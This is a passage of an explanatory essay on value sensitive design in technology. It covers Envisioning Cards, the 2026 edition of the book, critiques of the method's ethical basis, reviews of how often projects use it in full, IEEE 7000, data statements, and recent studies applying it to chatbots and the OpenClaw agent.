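Denning and colleagues instead adapted the procedure to choose a set of systems. They began with the contact device, since nobody disliked it, and looked for additions that would appeal to different people. The self-opening implant was a poor addition because the same patients tended to like both. The emergency wristband was a better choice, as seven of the 11 patients liked at least one of the two. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised this to nine, because the two patients who liked it had liked neither of the others. The remaining two patients liked none of the eight systems.

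Three patients who dislike a wristband have a reason to block it if everyone must use the same design, but not if they can choose something else. However, offering a range of systems creates usability, regulatory and economic complications, and anything that slows an emergency team can endanger the patient.

The numbers are too small to show which systems patients in general would prefer. The ratings also recorded dislike, which is milder than the strong objection in the book's version of the rule. The patients' reasons are probably more useful, because designers can act on them even if none of the eight systems is ever built. Some patients didn't want a wristband that would reveal their condition to strangers or keep reminding them of it, and several objected that the self-opening implant would change its state without notifying them.

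### Envisioning Cards and "progress, not perfection"

Both projects had trained researchers and time for surveys or interviews. Most engineers have neither, and many doubt that they are qualified to make moral judgements. In an interview quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman said they tell her that they are technical people, not moral philosophers, and that the idea of moral imagination "just paralyzes" them. She and her colleagues wanted a toolkit that these engineers could use quickly and confidently to build better, if not perfect, systems.

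The book's motto for this is "progress, not perfection". Friedman and Hendry compare human values with reliability and efficiency, which engineers pursue without expecting to achieve them completely. The comparison is only partly helpful, because an engineer can usually specify an acceptable failure rate for a server, while the motto sets no minimum for privacy or fairness. A company could make a small improvement to a harmful product and truthfully call it progress.

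The Envisioning Cards, which date from 2011, are the quickest tool in the book. The set has 32 cards, sorted by four criteria: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when use of a technology becomes widespread). For example, "Sustained Friendships" comes under time and "Crossing National Boundaries" under pervasiveness. Each card has a title and an evocative picture on one side, and a short explanation of its theme and a design activity on the other.

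The "Non-targeted Use" card shows how a team might work with the stakeholder cards. The book uses "nontargeted" for roles outside the expected ones, such as employees who game a shared work system or a trusted insider who steals. Suppose the designers of the invented entry system draw this card before they survey anyone. They might realise a resident could watch the door camera to learn when a neighbour's flat is empty, or when a former partner comes home. They could then show the picture only to the resident whose bell is ringing. Residents would then be voting on a better camera, and perhaps fewer than 12 would object.

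Designers have used the cards at several stages of their work. Daisy Yoo and colleagues gave them to homeless young people, police officers and service providers who had just built paper and clay models of a phone for staying safe, to prompt them to reconsider their designs. Participants in a professional workshop used them to anticipate the benefits and harms of persuasion profiling, the tailoring of messages to the kinds of persuasion that work on a particular person. To learn whether the cards lead to better products, researchers would have to compare teams that use them with similar teams that don't, and decide beforehand what counts as better.

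### The 2026 edition

MIT Press published a second edition in 2026. According to the lab's home page, Value Sensitive Design's *Designing with Moral & Technical Imagination*, 40% of the material is new. The book now has 22 methods instead of 17, 13 application areas instead of ten, eight hands-on teaching studios, and 16 Envisioning Cards. The studios and cards suit the aim of reaching people who have never worked with the founders.

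The new application areas are bias in computing and information systems, the subject of Friedman's 1996 paper with Nissenbaum; technology policy; and materials and imagination. The new methods include data statements, which describe the contents of language datasets, a set of Security Cards, and Diverse Voices. Diverse Voices is already in use for public policy. In a 2024 paper, Lassana Magassa and Friedman applied it to Washington State's Access to Justice Technology Principles. Anyone can now download and print the Envisioning Cards, and the University of Washington's bookstore still sells ready-made sets.

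## What is its ethical basis, and what shows that it works?

Interviews, cards and value dams help designers learn what people care about, but not whether people are right to care about it. The 2019 book also has no rule for deciding whose interests come first. Some philosophers have concluded that the method needs more moral theory, while other researchers have complained that it already rests on too many assumptions about what people everywhere value.

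### The thirteen values

The complaint about presuming too much is partly about a list that Friedman, Kahn and Borning offered in their 2006 paper as a starting point for identifying the values a system might affect. Nine of its thirteen entries are common in moral and legal argument: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability (whether everyone can use the system), trust, autonomy, informed consent and accountability. The other four are courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability.

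Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the founders' claims about universal values changed. In the early 2000s the founders were vague about whether any values are universal. In 2006 they were certain that some are. By 2019 Friedman and Hendry had retreated to saying that the method "does not articulate a definitive answer".

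Criticism had come from inside the group as well as outside. In 2009, Le Dantec's team argued that fieldwork should come before definitions. In 2012, Borning, one of the lab's founders, and Michael Muller argued that the method doesn't need a position on universal values. They wanted each list of values to come with its context. They also thought that researchers who write in an impersonal voice claim more impartiality than they have, since their own values shape the project too.

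A ready-made list is still useful. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* (2025) notes that it points designers to values that people widely consider important. But listing a value doesn't guarantee that it will get attention. Among the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 17 dealt with autonomy and 15 with privacy, but none with universal usability.

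### Does the method need an ethical theory?

The philosophers' complaint is older. In *Ethics and technology design* (2007), Albrechtslund objected that the method draws on ethical theory without making clear which theories or which values. Noëmi Manders-Huits added in 2011 that designers who use it have no way to tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren build their own case on both objections in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018).

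In the university plaza survey, some respondents thought the live display violated their privacy. Neither their objection nor the lack of objection from others settles whether the display is wrong. To decide that, a designer needs a moral premise, such as that nobody should appear on a stranger's screen without consenting. Philosophers call it the naturalistic fallacy to infer what ought to be from what is without such a premise. Jacobs and Huldtgren make the same point about universal values, arguing that even if every culture prized privacy, it would still be an open question whether people should.

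Friedman and Hendry defend leaving the choice of ethical theory open by arguing that moral philosophy is itself "rife with disagreement". Designers who want a theory can choose one, as Aimee van Wynsberghe did for healthcare robots. She used care ethics, which centres on the relationship between carer and patient. This let her judge a patient-lifting machine by its effect on that relationship as well as its safety. A robot that works alone and a powered suit worn by a nurse may both lift safely, but only the suit keeps the nurse in contact with the patient. Friedman and Hendry also argue that the method already has moral content, because it directs designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice.

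That second part of the reply is weaker than it sounds. The barcode tattoo for heart patients would have served well-being in an emergency, but it offended one patient's dignity. A commitment to both well-being and dignity doesn't help a designer choose between them when the two conflict.

Jacobs and Huldtgren think a "mid-level" theory would. They consider the grand theories too abstract, because knowing that one should maximise happiness isn't enough to work out how to secure a pacemaker. Reasoning from case to case isn't enough either, since one needs a principle to judge which cases are alike. Mid-level theories lie between the two. The best-known example is the set of principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. Each principle must be followed unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one.

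A team first makes such a principle specific by spelling out who must do what, when and to whom. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "no patient has to wear anything that reveals the implant to strangers". If two specific rules conflict, the team weighs them. Kantians and utilitarians can often accept the same rule for different reasons, which helps a design team where few people have studied philosophy.

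This probably would not have settled the matter of the tattoo. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the standard criticism that people rank and balance the same principles differently. They also let designers choose their own ethical theory, as Friedman and Hendry do, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether designers have to choose one.

Their case is most convincing on openness. Outsiders can dispute a team's principles if it names them at the outset, whereas a team that reports only its stakeholders' ratings can hide its own judgement behind them. But designers who choose a theory after seeing the conflict can choose the one that favours their preferred product.

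Only two of the 37 AI studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory, and the only practical effect Cociancig and Heuer saw was that the team replaced the founders' list with another finite list that had its own priorities. The new list gives the team a ranking, which is part of what Jacobs and Huldtgren want, but it may still leave values out. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) goes further and rebuilds the method around the capability approach, which evaluates an arrangement by what people are really able to do and be under it.

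The lack of a theory matters most when someone has to defend a binding decision. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) studied governments that must decide in advance whether to deploy data-sharing infrastructure for citizens with differing values. They found that value sensitive design, though widely used to bring public values into the design of such infrastructure, can justify the decision only to a limited extent.

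### How often do designers carry out the whole method?

Friedman and Hendry support the method mostly with examples of things people have built with it. Reviewers have since found that few projects follow it in full.

In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) found 229 contributions from 1996 to 2016 and could read 219. Researchers applied none of the three investigations (conceptual, empirical and technical) in 106 of these, only analysed values in 63, developed individual techniques in 22 and proposed extensions in 11. In the remaining 17, they developed a technology using all three investigations. Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) found in their review that researchers often neglect the technical investigations.

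Cociancig and Heuer looked only at AI and accepted studies with at least one investigation, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| | Winkler and Spiekermann | Cociancig and Heuer |
|---|---|---|
| Years of publication | 1996–2016 | 2000–2024 |
| Technology | Any | AI |
| Studies examined closely | 17 | 37 |
| Studies with all three investigations | 17 (a condition of selection) | 21 |
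| Studies that report iteration | 4 | 1 |

The AI researchers did technical work more often than Gerdes and Frandsen's finding suggests. But hardly any of them report returning to an earlier investigation, the step that is supposed to connect the three investigations. The count of one such study may be too strict, because Cociancig and Heuer also describe several studies whose teams refined a prototype after feedback.

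Friedman or Borning co-wrote nine of the 17 earlier projects, including three of the four that report iteration. Two of those three are the cookie project and CodeCOOP. The full method has worked mainly for its founders and their collaborators, so it's hard to know how well it would work for a team that had only read the book.

The write-ups would not help such a team much. Only three of the 17 give a specific or reproducible method for identifying stakeholders, and Winkler and Spiekermann could not clearly tell how any of the 17 arrived at its definitions of values. Seven recognised that values might be in tension, but only CodeCOOP used a structured procedure, called dams and flows, to deal with this. In the other six, it is unclear how the designers resolved the tensions they found.

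Published articles are an imperfect record of the process because researchers leave out steps to save space and companies may never publish at all. Even a perfect record would not show that the process leads to better products. That would take a controlled comparison, and there appears to be none. The plasma-window experiment had control groups, but it tested a display, not the method behind it. The founders' own circle treats evaluation as unfinished work. Friedman and Hendry helped organise a 2016 workshop in Leiden that led to a set of "grand challenges" for the field, and evaluation is one of the topics.

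### Industry and the IEEE 7000 standard

Friedman and Hendry wrote in 2019 that industry had yet to adopt value sensitive design widely. *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* similarly finds that the design methodologies practitioners use make limited use of it, though people have taken steps in the last few years to close the gap.

The most visible step came in 2021, when the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that sets technical standards, published IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Sarah Spiekermann, who co-wrote the review of the 17 projects, was vice-chair of the group that drafted it. An organisation that follows the standard describes the system and its setting, works out with stakeholders which values are at stake, ranks them, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design.

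The process in IEEE 7000 is close to value sensitive design, but it requires teams to consider the system from the viewpoints of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, while the founders of value sensitive design left ethical theory optional. The standard is therefore better evidence that the general idea has spread than that companies have adopted Friedman's method. Because it is a standard for a process, a firm can show that it followed every step and still sell a harmful product.

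In a dissertation on value-oriented technology design, Kathrin Bednar had participants who weren't philosophers analyse IT products from different ethical perspectives. The exercise made them more creative in thinking about values and helped them identify harms that might follow if the product became widespread. But they stayed optimistic about the technology and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves. This is a problem for Jacobs and Huldtgren as much as for the standard, because a designer may find a good objection by using an ethical theory and still build the product.

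### Data statements

Friedman's most concrete contribution to AI is a form for describing datasets. She developed it with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and they published it in 2018 as *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. Developers of language software train it on collections of text or speech, often with labels that people have added by hand. Bender and Friedman proposed that every such collection should come with a statement covering these points:

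- Curation rationale: why the makers chose these texts.
- Language variety: which language and dialect the dataset contains.
- Speaker demographic: who wrote or spoke the words, by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and so on.
- Annotator demographic: the same for the people who added the labels.
- Speech situation: when and where people produced the language, for whom, and whether they planned it.
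- Text characteristics: the genre and topic.
- Recording quality, for speech.
- Anything else relevant, plus the history of any older dataset inside the new one.

Suppose a company buys a dataset of posts, labeled abusive or harmless, to train a filter for abusive comments. If the annotators don't know some writers' dialect, they may mark ordinary phrases as abuse, and the filter will learn to do the same. In the terms of the 1996 paper, this is preexisting bias. If the labels are sound but the company uses the filter in a country where people speak differently, the bias is emergent. A buyer who reads the fields on language variety and annotators can spot either problem before anyone is wrongly banned.

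The statement exposes a mismatch but doesn't correct it, and it helps only if somebody reads it. It also suits a dataset of known origin better than one scraped from millions of web pages, because the makers of a scraped dataset can hardly say who the speakers were.

McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman revised the form in *Data Statements: From Technical Concept to Community Practice* (2023). They held a workshop with people who work on language technology to find gaps in the original, then compared the result with datasheets for datasets, a rival form that isn't specific to language. They published a new version with a guide to writing data statements. The reviewers rarely found this kind of return to an earlier design.

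### Chatbots and agents

Cociancig and Heuer found that only one of the 37 AI studies mentions generative AI, and that researchers follow much the same procedure whether they are studying a chatbot or a military drone.

Language models may need something different. A programmer can write a rule that makes a browser refuse third-party cookies, but not one that makes a language model respect privacy. This is because, as *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) explains, the model represents values probabilistically, having learned them from large datasets that may not match what its users need. Some AI systems also adapt to each user or keep learning from data, so what stakeholders said before the launch may not fit the system a year later. Many stakeholders also lack the expertise to see which value each algorithm would serve when designers ask them to help choose between algorithms.

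Researchers have begun to apply the list of thirteen anyway. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) is a study of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot's operator gives it before the user types anything. For each of three topics, participants chose up to five of the thirteen values as most important and explained their choices. They then rated all thirteen for the prompts as a whole. A survey like this can show which of the listed values matter most to people. It is less likely to reveal a value that isn't on the list, although participants may mention one in their explanations.

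*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) suggests what such a survey could miss. Ma, Yang and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and carries out tasks on request, such as editing files. They used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts from 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between January and April 2026, and to label each with the main value at stake and whether the agent's user had found that value supported. That left 73,093 posts.

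They started with twelve of the thirteen values, dropping courtesy, and added nine after reading a sample of posts. They then sorted the 21 values into six groups.

| Group | Values from the 2006 list | Values added | Posts in which the value was met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Autonomy, human welfare, calmness | None | 77 |
| Reviewability | Accountability, informed consent | Transparency, meaningful human control | 54 |
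| Affordable operation | Environmental sustainability | Affordability, resource stewardship | 48 |
| Dependable operation | Trust | Dependability, repairability | 47 |
| Bounded reach | Privacy, identity, property | Security, data sovereignty, contextual integrity | 44 |
| Equitable access | Universal usability, freedom from bias | None | 43 |

The nine added values account for 60% of the posts. Dependability alone makes up almost 20% and affordability 14%. One user discovered that the agent was calling a paid model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. No study in Cociancig and Heuer's review addressed universal usability, but it was the fifth most common value in the posts, at 8%, often because people struggled to install the agent or log in.

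This supports Le Dantec's group, since a team that kept to the list would have missed most of what these people wrote about. Manders-Huits could reply that a wish for smaller bills is the kind of preference she meant. That wish would be a value under the founders' 2006 definition, but their 2019 definition, which focuses on morality, leaves this unclear. Cost isn't obviously trivial, however, if it determines who can use the agent.

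Ma and colleagues conclude that designers should pay more attention to the conditions people set on an agent's work, such as what it may spend, what it may open and when it must ask. The value at stake was met in 68% of posts about how well the agent did a task, but in only 11% of posts about exposure to risk. Some of that gap is to be expected, because someone posting about leaked data is unlikely to be describing a value that the agent upheld.

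The labels are also less certain than the sample size suggests. Human coders agreed with the model's labels at least 90% of the time, but they could see those labels while checking them, and they worked on the same 400 posts that the team had used to refine its definitions. Prolific posters may be counted many times. The team also kept only first-hand accounts of using OpenClaw or trying to, which is a more basic limitation for a method that began by looking beyond "users". For example, someone who sends a private message to an inbox that the agent reads is an indirect stakeholder, but would appear in the data only if the inbox's owner mentioned it.
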